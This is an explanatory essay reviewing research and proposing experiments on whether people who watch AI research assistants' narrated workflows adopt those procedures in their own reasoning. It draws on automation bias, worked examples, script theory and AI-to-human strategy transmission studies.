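# Do AI-narrated research workflows change how people structure their own reasoning?

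## What it would mean to adopt an AI's way of doing research

An AI research assistant is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to take a question, search for material, read it and write a report with citations. According to Google's product page *Gemini Deep Research*, the category began in December 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral now offer close equivalents. While these assistants work, they display a running account, or *narrated workflow*, of the steps they are supposedly taking.

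A person who reads enough of an AI assistant's accounts of its research might begin to work the same way without the assistant. The assistant follows a *procedural script*, an ordered set of steps for a kind of task. *Procedural adoption* means taking over that script as one's own way of working. Adoption would matter most for overseers, who are responsible for checking an AI system's work and can reject it, because a checker who follows the same steps as the system may overlook the same things. Procedural adoption is easy to confuse with two much better documented effects, handing work to machines and deferring to their answers.

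### What the user sees

OpenAI's current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, outlines the process for users. The user describes the outcome they need and can choose websites or files for ChatGPT to draw on. ChatGPT then proposes a research plan, which the user can change before the research starts. During the research, the user can follow its progress and interrupt to adjust the focus or sources. The final report includes a table of contents, a list of sources used and a history of the research activity.

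Mistral's *Deep Research* describes the simplest version of the script: make a search plan, browse the web, synthesize. Users can add, remove or reorder the steps of the plan, and a progress widget shows live updates, search summaries and reasoning. The report opens with a short summary of the findings, followed by the detailed analysis and the sources. Mistral is phasing this feature out in favour of an equivalent elsewhere in its product. Google's version has four stages, which it calls planning, searching, reasoning and reporting, and a "thinking panel" that shows users what the model has found so far and what comes next. Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* describes a series of searches that build on each other, followed by an answer with citations.

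AI research tools can give users a lot to watch. In *The UX of Deep Research*, Edward Benson (2025) reported runs of OpenAI's tool that had more than 60 steps and took over 15 minutes. As an experiment, Benson asked for a report on a meaningless string of characters. The status window showed the assistant trying one kind of site after another, rejecting near matches, reading about text encodings and running code to see whether any of them would make the string readable, but it hid the details of the code. After 12 minutes the assistant produced a full report arguing that the string meant nothing. Someone who watched the whole run would have seen a fairly good demonstration of how to rule things out.

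It is unclear how many people watch these workflows as they run. Mistral tells users that they need not wait. According to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, a report usually takes five to ten minutes, and the user can leave the chat and get a notification when it is done. A user who leaves sees the plan and the report but very little in between. Any study of how narrated workflows affect people therefore has to establish that its participants looked at the narration.

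The running account is also only part of what the model produces on the way to an answer. Current models write a long working text, the *reasoning trace*, and most products show a summary of it at best. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, states that the reader sees "never the raw chain of thought". A different model writes the summary, and many models return no thinking text at all by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with the raw text withheld and a summary available on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* likewise describes its "thought summaries" as condensed versions of the model's raw thoughts. In an example from OpenAI, the model is asked for the capital of France and returns the answer with a short first-person summary, in which it considers whether to keep the reply brief or add a hint of the city's charm.

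Some of the narration is not a summary of reasoning. Anthropic's recent models can write short progress updates between actions, describing what they just found and what they will do next. Anthropic describes these updates as "written for the person watching the agent rather than as reasoning". The models can skip them, and they write fewer of them in long chains of actions, so the account of a long task may be less complete.

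Users can copy only the research procedure they see on the screen. Whether it matches the AI's underlying process matters for oversight, but people can learn a procedure as easily from an inaccurate account as from an accurate one.

### One question, three effects

Henrik, an invented user, sleeps badly and wants to know whether magnesium tablets would help. He has always handled such questions by making a guess, looking for somebody who disagrees with it, and calling a cousin who is a pharmacist. This time he gives the question to an AI research assistant. It proposes a plan, runs a couple of dozen searches, shows a line or two about each source, summarizes the sources, and concludes that the tablets are worth trying.

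Henrik has handed over the searching, the reading and most of the comparing. This is *cognitive offloading*. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as the use of physical action to change how much information processing a task requires, "so as to reduce cognitive demand". Its everyday examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. Tilting one's head needs no tool, so this definition is slightly wider than the sense that matters for AI, which is the use of an outside aid to reduce the mental work of a task. Offloading in this sense is not a mistake, since Henrik has saved an evening and could still read the report critically.

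Suppose he does not, and buys the tablets. He may now be showing *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. The term comes from research on cockpits. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her group, working with Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center, divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. Skitka explains in *Automation* that people make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid without checking it against other available information, or despite contrary information. Henrik would commit an omission error if the report left out that its trials had enrolled only people over sixty and he never thought to ask. He would commit a commission error if one of the linked sources plainly found no effect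 and he followed the recommendation anyway.

Skitka's first experiment in that report shows how strongly people can defer to an automated aid. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave directives. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments, unlike the aid, were always right.

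The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81 per cent when the true figure was 94, so overconfidence in the aid does not explain why they followed it. The group with the aid also did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84 for the group without it. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

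Neither effect requires Henrik to have learnt anything about how to do research. Suppose that a week later he has used up his monthly allowance of research tasks and wants to know whether an expensive dog food is worth the money. He uses an ordinary search engine. He lists sub-questions, searches for each in turn, makes a note on every page he opens, summarises the notes and draws his conclusion from the summary. He makes no guess at the start and does not ring the cousin. This is procedural adoption if he works this way because he watched the assistant do it and would not have done so otherwise.

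Offloading could easily occur without adoption. Henrik can hand over a job without attending to how it gets done, and go back to his old way when the machine is unavailable. Offloading may even make adoption less likely, since he gets no practice in the steps he hands over. For automation bias, there is evidence that it can occur without adoption. The aid in Skitka's experiment gave notices and directives but did not display a method of inquiry that anyone could have copied, and the students still deferred to it. So if users of a research assistant accept its wrong answers, we can't infer from that alone whether they have adopted its steps. The same is true of cognitive surrender, Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's output as one's own answer with little scrutiny.

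The reverse is also possible. Henrik could distrust the report, leave the tablets on the shelf and still pick up the habit of listing sub-questions before he looks anything up.

*Carry-over* is any effect of working with an AI that is still measurable when the person later works without it, and procedural adoption is only one form of it. If Henrik scores lower at judging health claims after a year with the assistant, that could mean he adopted a poor procedure or that he is out of practice at his own.

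### What a direct test would need

A direct test of whether people adopt an AI's procedure would need to randomly assign them to see different procedures, test them later without AI, and measure which steps they take and in what order, as well as how well they score.

Random assignment matters more than usual here because the workflow is so ordinary. A 2025 talk on the site of the conference organizer AI Engineer shows a Gemini plan about small nuclear reactors, with a card that reads "Research Websites, Analyze Results, Create Report". Many people worked in that order before any AI showed it to them, so finding that Gemini users follow it when working without Gemini is very weak evidence that they learned it there.

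Comparing AI users with non-users helps, but it can only show that something about the AI changed the users. To test whether people adopt the procedure they see, a study would need to compare two groups who get the same answer from the same sources but watch different procedures. One group might see a plan, searches, notes, a summary and a conclusion, while the other sees the AI start with a guess, look for the best evidence against it, revise the guess and then conclude. If people adopt what they see, the way the two groups do research should later diverge, with each group's approach becoming more like the procedure it watched.

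Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, works out much of the necessary logic for a neighbouring problem, namely whether people who check claims with AI become better or worse at checking new claims later. Trattner's central quantity, the Epistemic Transfer Effect, is in simplified form

ETE = E[Y(c) − Y(k)]

Here Y(c) is a person's later accuracy on new claims after practice of type c, Y(k) is the accuracy the same person would have had after practice of type k, and E is the average over people and claims. Nobody can start fresh with both kinds of practice, so the comparison needs random assignment. The proposed conditions are an AI that gives its verdict first, an AI that shows evidence and asks for the user's judgment first, practice without AI, and an unrelated activity.

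The same contrast could measure procedural adoption with a different outcome. Let S be the similarity between the steps a person takes and displayed script A. The adoption effect is the average of S among people who watched script A, minus its average among people who watched script B. Trattner's caution that an experiment randomizing two interfaces identifies the combined effect of everything that differs between them applies here too. If script B also takes longer to watch or requires more clicking, the extra effort could produce the difference.

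The delayed test needs new questions, since people may just remember the answers to old ones. It also needs an interval because, as Trattner points out, a researcher may otherwise mistake short-lived activation for lasting change. To test procedural adoption, participants must also keep ordinary web search and somewhere to take notes, or there will be hardly any steps to observe. Trattner separates this delayed comparison from what the paper calls Tool-Removal Cost, the immediate difference in performance with and without the tool. A large difference means that the tool contributes a lot at the moment of use. Trattner says explicitly that it does not measure lost skill, and it does not measure adoption either.

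The closest study to this design tested a fact-checking system. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) had 961 people evaluate claims or read unrelated news, then tested them again ten days later without the system, partly on claims that no participant had seen. They wanted to know whether users had internalized the verification procedure well enough to reproduce it alone, which is very nearly the question here. One group explored evidence with the system's help and got no verdict, while another got a finished verdict with its evidence. A group that searched for evidence on its own was added in a later phase, so people were not randomly assigned between it and the other groups.

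The AI conditions, however, differ in how much of the procedure the system carries out. They do not compare one order of steps with another, and users of the exploratory version could choose among four strategies in any order. The main outcome is accuracy, which does not reliably show what procedure a person followed. Someone can follow a demonstrated method faithfully and still misjudge the claim, or judge it correctly without the method, for example by asking a pharmacist.

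Measuring the steps people take is laborious but possible. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) has a codebook for students' workflows before and after they saw demonstrations of AI use. It distinguishes, for example, students who try a problem first and turn to AI when stuck, those who let AI lead them through the steps from the outset, and those who solve the problem alone and then compare their method with the AI's line by line. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) tracked sequences of steps over three waves. On simple problems, "Think - Solve" remained the typical pattern, with AI as a quick check, while on complex ones AI moved from the margins to the middle of the sequence. Both schemes include AI among the steps, so they describe how people work with it. A test of whether people have adopted an AI's way of doing research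 would apply similar coding to people working without AI.

Once a researcher has the sequences, comparing them takes only simple arithmetic. One common measure, edit distance, is the smallest number of steps one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into another. Henrik's evening with the dog food might be coded as "plan, search, note, search, note, summarize, conclude". That is two edits from "plan, search, note, summarize, conclude" and six from "guess, look for contrary evidence, revise, conclude". If the coders count looking for contrary evidence as "search", the six drops to five. Still coarser categories would make the two scripts hard to tell apart, so the categories have to be fine enough to distinguish the displays.

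Evidence that someone has adopted an AI's way of doing research should also rest more on what they do (their searches, the pages they open, when they first write down a conclusion) than on what they report. Someone who has watched many narrated workflows may well describe their work as planning, searching and synthesizing when they actually made a guess and called a relative.

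## Theories of how a displayed procedure could become a habit

Educational psychologists have long studied how people learn a procedure by watching someone else carry it out. They weren't studying AI research assistants, but several of their theories imply that people will adopt a procedure they are shown under some conditions but not others.

### Learning from a demonstration

A worked example is a problem printed with every step of its solution. Beginners often learn more from studying a few of these than from solving the same problems unaided. The usual explanation comes from cognitive load theory, associated with the psychologist John Sweller. Working memory is small, and a beginner who is searching for a solution has little of it left for noticing which method worked. The advantage shrinks as learners improve, and can reverse, because the printed steps then repeat what they already know.

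Like a worked example, a narrated workflow shows a question, some steps and an answer. However, students study worked examples because they will have to solve the next problem themselves, while Henrik, the invented user from the previous section, only wants to know about magnesium. If the theory of worked examples applies here, people should adopt the procedure most readily when they have no settled way of looking things up and expect to do the next search alone, and an experienced librarian should pick up very little.

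*Cognitive Apprenticeship* (Collins, Brown and Newman, 1986) applies the idea of apprenticeship to reading, writing and mathematics, and adds an account of what has to follow the demonstration. A later article of the same title from the AFT, an American teachers' union, explains that apprentices can see the work they are learning, whereas a pupil can't see how somebody else understands a paragraph. Teachers can get round this by thinking aloud. They then coach the pupil through the task and gradually withdraw their help until the pupil does all of it.

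AI research assistants think aloud, in a sense, but they mostly leave out the other parts of cognitive apprenticeship. They don't watch the user search and correct mistakes, and they do the whole job again the next time the user asks. A study could test the theory by comparing two versions of the same assistant. One would do all the research every time while the user watches. The other would demonstrate the procedure once, then leave the user a larger share of the steps on each new question. Cognitive apprenticeship predicts that users would be much more likely to adopt the procedure with the second version. Current products are closer to the first.

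### Effects that outlast the machine

Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, distinguished effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works with it, from effects *of* it, which carry over afterwards. Salomon's later article, *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies*, illustrates the difference with a metronome. A pianist may keep better time while it ticks without necessarily having a better sense of rhythm afterwards.

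Salomon and colleagues argued that both kinds of effect depend on the person's "mindful engagement" in the partnership. An earlier article, *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology* (Salomon, 1990), described the effects of computers as durable "cognitive residues" that generalize to other tasks, and proposed "skill stretching" as one way they arise. A skill seems unlikely to stretch unless the person uses it. A pianist still has to play the notes, but someone who gives a question to a research assistant may do no research.

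The theory therefore predicts that whether people adopt a procedure depends on what they do while they watch it. An experimenter could show everyone the same narrated workflow and ask a random half to predict each step before it appears. If mindful engagement matters, the people who made predictions should later work more like the assistant than those who just watched. Users who leave the chat and come back for the report should not adopt the steps they missed.

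### The scripts people already have

People who start using an AI assistant already have their own ways of looking things up. The script theory of guidance is the theory that deals most directly with such existing habits. *Toward a Script Theory of Guidance in Computer-Supported Collaborative Learning* (Fischer, Kollar and colleagues, 2013) sets out the theory for students who work together online. An *internal script* is a person's own knowledge of how an activity goes, and an *external script* is a set of instructions or prompts from a teacher or website.

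The theory uses theatre terms for the parts of an internal script. The "play" is the whole activity, including the order of its "scenes". A "scriptlet" is a short run of actions within a scene, such as stating a claim and then giving evidence for it. A "role" is what one participant does across scenes. Henrik's play for health questions has three scenes: he makes a guess, looks for somebody who disagrees, and calls his cousin the pharmacist. People assemble these plays from available parts to suit their goals and the situation, rather than storing them as fixed sequences.

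In Fischer and colleagues' theory, people in an unfamiliar activity borrow parts from activities they know. If they use the same combination repeatedly, it becomes a new play. If a combination fails to get them what they want, they are likely to change it. Fischer and colleagues also warn that what a learner acquires is not "a simple mirror image" of the external script.

This makes people more likely to adopt part of the procedure than to copy all of it. Henrik might start listing sub-questions and still call the cousin, but later in the evening. A study that looked only for the assistant's complete sequence would miss this change, so studies should also record which steps people add, drop or move.

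Some evidence suggests that people can adopt a procedure they have seen. In one study that Fischer and colleagues discuss, Rummel and Spada (2005) had 72 students of psychology and medicine work on patient cases by video link. Students who first observed a model collaboration learned from it how to collaborate. In another, Stegmann and colleagues (2012) had 48 students discuss online in groups of three. Those given a form with separate boxes for a claim, its grounds and its qualification learned more about argumentation than those without the boxes.

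Both studies examined something different from AI narration, though. The model collaboration was meant to teach, and the boxes gave students instructions on what to write, whereas a narrated workflow mostly describes what the machine is doing. Mistral's editable plan is a partial exception, since users who reorder its steps have at least thought about the order. Fischer and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the studies they cite came with other explanations and that together they don't definitively test the theory.

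The same theory also gives reasons to expect little adoption. It holds that people learn knowledge better the more actively they apply it, so watching alone may teach little. In the most relevant study, Wecker and colleagues (2010) tested an external script for searching for information together in lessons on genetic engineering. The script faded out over several weeks for one group and stayed in place for another. The first group did not internalize it any better. This suggests that taking the guidance away is not enough to make people carry on by themselves, though either group may still have learned something. In a later study of argumentation, fading did help when learning partners monitored whether students kept to the strategy, but Henrik has nobody to monitor him.

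Existing habits may also survive because they never visibly fail. Kapur and Kinzer (2009) had 177 science students work in groups on either well-defined or ill-defined problems. The groups with ill-defined problems failed more often, but their members later did better on an ill-defined problem when working alone. Fischer and colleagues take this as preliminary support for the idea that failure makes people revise their scripts. If so, offloading would help preserve old habits. If Henrik gives every hard question to the assistant, he never sees his own method fail and has no reason to replace it. The theory predicts that people are more likely to adopt the assistant's procedure if they first try a question their own way, get it wrong, and then watch the assistant get it right.

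### The argument that shared models standardize reasoning

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) make the boldest case for adoption in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, a review of research on language models. They argue that these models are making people's language, opinions and reasoning more alike. The journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published the argument as an opinion paper in March 2026, according to Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*.

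According to one theory, language models favour common patterns over rare ones because they learn to predict likely continuations of text, and that text overrepresents some languages and cultures. Very large numbers of people then use the same few models, absorb some of these patterns, and repeat them in what they write and say.

*Chain-of-thought prompting* gets a model to write out intermediate reasoning steps before it answers. Sourati and colleagues think that its success may discourage intuitive or associative styles of thinking, which are harder to write out as steps. They add that as people come to treat such formats as the normal way to reason, the formats "risk becoming internalized by users", which is very nearly a prediction of procedural adoption.

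Most of the evidence the review cites is about other effects. Anderson and colleagues (2024) found that people who used ChatGPT came up with more ideas, and more detailed ones, but that the ideas were less varied in meaning. Dang and colleagues (2023) found that writers tended to choose among a model's suggestions instead of writing explicit instructions for it. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that people who wrote with a model that favoured one view moved towards that view in a later survey, which shows carry-over of an opinion rather than a procedure. The review also cites work by Medin and Atran in which Menominee children often grouped animals by ecological relationships, while European-American children tended to use taxonomic categories. This work supports the premise that experience shapes how people reason, but it did not involve AI.

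As the review describes them, none of these studies tests whether watching different procedures changes how people later order their own steps without AI. The claim about internalization is an inference, which Sourati and colleagues present as a risk. In discussing open questions, they note the lack of long-term studies tracking changes in people's reasoning strategies.

It is also possible for results to converge without any adoption. If ten people give the same question to the same model, they will get similar reports even if all ten would have gone about it in their own way. To test the argument, one would have to look at how much people differ from each other when they work without AI. Let d(i, j) be the edit distance, or number of changes, between the steps of person i and those of person j. Then

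D = the average of d(i, j) over all pairs of people

If a single displayed script is standardizing people's methods, D should fall over time and people's sequences should move towards that script. A fall in D alone could have other causes, such as a new school curriculum.

Sourati and colleagues suggest that users may take on a model's language or framing without noticing, whereas Salomon and colleagues argued that lasting effects depend on mindful engagement. The experiment in which half the viewers predict each step would help decide between these views, because unnoticed influence should also affect those who only watch. Unlike the educational theories, Sourati and colleagues' argument also extends to people who do not use AI. Sourati told Grimmett that someone surrounded by people who think and speak in a certain way would feel pressure to align with them. If so, comparing users with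 non-users would understate the effect, because non-users may have picked up the same habits from colleagues.

### What there is to copy

These theories assume that AI models have a recognizable way of reasoning that differs from people's. In November 2025 the news site The Decoder reported that models fell back on linear step-by-step processing on messy problems, while humans monitored themselves and switched between ways of representing the problem. The report covered the first version of *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 170,000 reasoning traces from models with only 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. The revised version has far more human data, and some of the findings have changed.

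For the revision, 236 people thought aloud while they solved some of 30 problems, producing 1,346 usable transcripts. Fifteen text models solved the same problems. Ten were story problems with a calculation in them, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended case analyses. The researchers then scored every trace for 28 elements of reasoning, from 0 for absent to 2 for clearly present. Longer traces contain more of everything, so they adjusted each score s for the number of words w:

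s′ = s × log(368) / log(w)

The median trace had 368 words. On one problem, about a friend who is slow to answer texts, one person talked for 285 words and one model wrote 744. A score of 2 becomes about 2.09 for the person and 1.79 for the model.

The finding about linear chains held up. Models averaged 1.82 for putting steps in sequence, against 1.09 for people, and 1.69 for *forward chaining* (reasoning from known facts towards the goal), against 1.11 for people. But both groups used less step-by-step reasoning on open-ended problems than on well-defined ones, so the claim that linear processing takes over on such problems no longer holds.

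The finding about representation was the opposite, with models scoring 0.74 for reformulating the problem and people 0.47. Of the 28 elements, 25 were more common in the models' traces, including checking individual steps. This may be partly because people thinking aloud leave out well-practised steps. The human traces showed more awareness of the situation and of one's own knowledge and limits.

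Kargupta and colleagues found the clearest difference in self-monitoring between people and models when they compared types of problem. People kept track of their goals and their own limits slightly more on ill-defined problems than on well-defined ones, and checked their work about as much on both. Models did all three less on ill-defined problems. Kargupta and colleagues suggest this is because models learn to check themselves in training on problems whose answers a computer can verify.

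Models also tended to start solving too early. In a larger collection of model traces, 45 per cent of those on diagnosis problems opened with forward chaining, while the pattern most associated with success began by identifying the problem's relevant features. Someone who adopted the models' typical procedure would therefore start working towards an answer at once, proceed in an orderly way, and check less when the question has no clear answer.

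It is doubtful that users could learn this script from a commercial research assistant. Kargupta and colleagues analysed the full traces of models that were mostly solving set problems, whereas users of the major assistants see summaries and progress updates about searches. A summary could leave out failed attempts and repeated checks, making the model's path look straighter than it was. People are most likely to copy the broad sequence of planning, searching and synthesizing, which appears on the screen every time.

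### When copying would help

Adopting an AI's procedure need not make people worse at research. Of the 1,346 human attempts, 836 were marked incorrect, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Correct attempts also contained more forward chaining, which models do a lot of. It averaged 1.64 in correct attempts and 0.78 in incorrect ones, the largest gap for any element. This is some evidence against the worry about linear reasoning, but it is only a correlation. People who know how to solve a problem probably find it easier to describe in orderly steps. An AI model also did the marking, and it may have been biased toward answers laid out as a model would.

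Kargupta and colleagues tested the effect of a good script on models rather than people. They turned the patterns found in successful traces into written guidance and placed it before new problems in the prompt. The most capable third of the models improved from 59.0 to 64.3 per cent correct, with the largest gain on dilemmas. The least capable third scored 3.6 points lower, perhaps because following a plan while solving a problem is itself demanding.

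If people respond similarly, a displayed script would help good reasoners and hinder poor ones. Research on worked examples suggests instead that beginners should gain the most. Detailed guidance can also hinder people who do not need it. In a study of 48 education students, Mäkitalo and colleagues (2005) found that step-level prompts in online discussions impeded learning. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the students may already have known the steps.

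The type of question probably matters as much as the person. Someone who copied all of the models' habits might do better on problems with a definite answer, where models often check their work, and worse on open-ended problems, where models check less. An experiment on adoption should include both kinds and score them separately, since a gain on one could cancel out a loss on the other in a combined score.

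## Experiments on whether people keep an AI's strategy after it is gone

The best-known cases of people learning a strategy from a machine come from board games. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with a strategy that observers described as alien. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people have become significantly better at Go as a result. It also cites a study that found subtler changes in opening moves, which look less alien when compared with the game's long history. In chess, grandmasters applied concepts from an AI system after seeing only a few examples of its play.

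These players used a machine's ideas without the machine present, as procedural adoption would require. But no one randomly assigned Go players to see AlphaGo's games, and serious players study hard and soon find out whether a new idea wins. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore designed a simple game in which they could control who learned from a machine.

### A strategy that outlived the machine

The game takes place on a network of 12 points joined by 30 links. Each link is worth between −50 and +400 points, and the player makes ten moves, trying to collect as many points as possible. Players can see the links leading out of the points they have visited, but not what lies further on. A cautious player soon finds two points joined by links worth 200 and goes back and forth between them, for at most 2,000 points. The best strategy begins with three losses of 50, which lead to a part of the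 network where links are worth 400. The highest possible score is therefore

3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

People rarely find this out for themselves. One participant wrote, "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all." Practice did not help, since players who worked alone avoided losses more and more over six practice rounds. The machine player was a small neural network that learned by trial and error on 1,000 practice networks in about five minutes. It also found the cautious strategy first, but then moved on to the better one.

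Brinkmann and colleagues recruited 1,155 people online and randomly assigned them to 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations contained only people, while in the other fifteen, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation and none after that. First-generation players practised alone and then recorded their solutions to four networks. Each later player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, knowing that some players might be machines but not which ones. Four times, the learner watched a replay of the chosen player's moves on a network, repeated the moves, and then tried the same network alone. The learner then solved four new networks without help, and the next generation learned from these solutions.

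Because the test networks were new, copying a remembered route was no use. Players had to learn the general idea of accepting losses early.

In the human-only populations, one person out of 600 discovered the best strategy, and four others then learned it. In all 15 mixed populations, at least one person in the generation after the machines learned it, and in nine of them people were still using it in the last generation. This count is generous, because a generation qualified if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points. But over the four later generations, players in mixed populations also earned an average of about 309 points more per network than players in human-only ones. The advantage fell from about 405 points for people who could learn directly from the machines to about 229 for the final generation, so some of the benefit was lost as people taught each other.

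The researchers also compared each move people made with the move that most of the three trained machines would have made in the same position. In the generation after the machines, the odds of a match were about three times as high in mixed populations as in human-only ones, and in the last generation they were still about twice as high.

Many players could also explain the strategy. Everyone described their approach in writing before and after watching a demonstrator, and nobody saw anyone else's description. In the mixed populations, the share who mentioned deliberately accepting losses rose from 2.7 per cent before watching to 39.8 per cent after, and the share after watching was between roughly 30 and 50 per cent in every generation. One player's advice began, "Take a loss for the first three moves". In the human-only populations, the share after watching was 1.9 per cent. However, seven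 of the 120 people in the first human-only generation hinted at the strategy in writing but could not carry it out.

This is strong evidence that people can learn a counterintuitive strategy from a machine, use it on new problems and pass it on to people who never saw the machine. It is weaker evidence of how long any one person keeps the strategy. The strategy lasted for five generations because different people kept learning it, but the median participant finished in under 14 minutes and nobody came back for a later test.

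The experiment also differs from watching a research assistant in two ways. People saw only the machine's moves, with no narration or explanation. They then had to repeat those moves themselves, with money at stake, whereas Henrik can read about magnesium without doing any of the research. According to the educational theories, that practice could matter a great deal, and the experiment cannot show whether watching alone would have been enough.

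People copied the machines for their scores, not because they were machines. Most participants (86.7 per cent) chose the demonstrator with the highest score, which in the generation after the machines was usually a machine. An earlier experiment with a related game had a less lasting result. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022), an algorithm improved people's performance for a while, but later generations did not sustain the improvement. People also seemed to copy the algorithm less often than they copied humans who did equally well.

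### Whether a research script could spread in the same way

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that, for a machine to make a lasting change to how people solve problems, its strategy must be hard for people to discover by themselves, easy enough to learn and pass on, and visibly better than what they already do. The range of strategies that meet these conditions can be narrow. In their pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without help from machines, while strategies that required long, precise sequences of moves were too complex to learn.

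The researchers explored these conditions further in a simulation. Each simulated agent makes k attempts to find a strategy. An attempt is aimed at the better strategy with probability q, and such an attempt succeeds with probability d. The chance of finding the better strategy at least once is then

P = 1 − (1 − qd)^k

Each simulated human made 10 attempts and, on average, aimed 1 per cent of them at the better strategy. If an attempt aimed at that strategy has a 1 per cent chance of finding it (d = 0.01), each human has about a one in a thousand chance of discovering it. A simulated machine that makes 1,000 attempts and divides them evenly between the two strategies has a chance of more than 99 per cent. Even when discovered, the better strategy failed to spread and persist if it was hard to copy. It also did worse when scores were noisy or when agents paid little attention to differences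 in performance.

The script "search, summarize, conclude" doesn't meet the first condition because it was already common before AI assistants, so the script as a whole has little chance of changing human culture in the way Brinkmann and colleagues describe.

A person could still adopt a method they already knew. Henrik may have known that he could read several pages and summarize them, but called his cousin out of habit. If watching the assistant makes him read and summarize more often, that is still procedural adoption, but it would be hard to detect. Researchers might more easily detect the adoption of unusual parts of a workflow. For example, few people rule out explanations as patiently as the assistant in Benson's experiment did, so it would be more noticeable if they started to.

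The outline of the script is easy to learn, but the skills within each step are harder because a one-line progress update leaves out how to choose search terms or decide which source to believe. A user could therefore learn the order of the steps without getting better at any of them.

The most doubtful condition is that people can see that the method works better. Players of the network game saw every potential demonstrator's score and got feedback on their own attempts. Henrik gets no score for his conclusion about magnesium, and he may never learn whether it was right, let alone whether the cousin would have done better. He might copy the assistant anyway because its report looks thorough, but then a bad procedure with a polished report would spread as easily as a good one. If Brinkmann and colleagues are right about visible success, people should adopt AI procedures more readily in work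 with quick, clear feedback, such as fixing a computer program, than in research on open questions.

### Giving people strategies instead of answers

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments, with 1,100 participants in total, that were closer to the way people use chatbots. A language model gave some participants answers and others guidance on finding answers, while a third group had no help. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute before doing the same kind of task alone.

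In the first experiment, 460 people thought of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. For each of three objects, one group saw seven ideas from the model. Another saw seven strategies based on SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist that suggests, for example, substituting or combining things. For the final object, nobody had help. A computer model trained on human ratings scored each idea's originality from 1 to 5.

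The groups' ideas were about equally original while help was available. On the final object, people who had received strategies were significantly less original than those who had never had help (p = 0.009, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the strategies had no effect). People who had received ideas did not differ reliably from the group that had never had help (p = 1.000). All three groups produced about the same number of ideas.

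The strategies also seem to have made each person's ideas less varied. Kumar and colleagues used a language model to measure how much each person's ideas differed in meaning. They differed less in the strategy group than in the group without help, both while the strategies were on the screen (p = 0.041) and afterward (p = 0.017). The researchers call this lasting homogenization and warn that AI systems that supply frameworks for thinking could make people's ideas more similar even after people stop using the systems.

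This could be a sign of procedural adoption. If people keep asking themselves what they could substitute or combine, they may well keep producing similar ideas. The strategy group's final ideas also tended to resemble the group's earlier ideas more than the unaided group's final ideas resembled its own earlier ones, although the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.052).

But Kumar and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite, that originality fell because people had not internalized the strategies well enough to use them alone. Perhaps people remembered a crude version of the checklist and applied it badly. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because the scores are based on people's ideas rather than how they arrived at them.

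The evidence that people's ideas became more like each other's is weaker. While help was available, ideas varied across people by a similar amount in all three groups. Kumar and colleagues report less variety in the strategy group afterwards, but they give no significance test for this. So the result only weakly supports Sourati and colleagues' argument that language models are making people think alike.

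In the second experiment, 640 people did word puzzles. Each puzzle gives three words, such as "shelf", "log" and "worm", and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them ("book"). One group saw the model's answers to three puzzles. Another saw words associated with each clue and was encouraged to make the connection themselves. On two final puzzles without help, the group given associated words had accuracy 10.6 percentage points lower than people who had never had help (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). The group given answers did not differ significantly from people who had never had help.

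The true uncertainty is probably greater than reported, because the analysis seems to have treated each person's two answers as independent. The reported statistics imply about 1,260 separate observations from about half as many people.

It is also unclear whether the guidance group adopted a strategy. The associated words were useful only while the model supplied them, and people may have found it harder to come up with their own afterwards. Kumar and colleagues point out that the guidance was longer than the answers and may have left people more tired. The guidance group may also have put in less effort, since *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people gave up more often after losing access to AI.

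Other research suggests that explanations from an AI can help. Bianchi, Zou and Zhou (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, analysed people's conversations with an assistant in two studies of problem-solving games, with 139 and 111 participants. People did better alone afterwards if the assistant had explained the current state of the problem, and worse if it had told them what to do next. These are correlations, however, and the people who got explanations may already have been more interested in the game. Participants in these studies also talked with the assistant, unlike Kumar and colleagues' participants, who read a fixed list.

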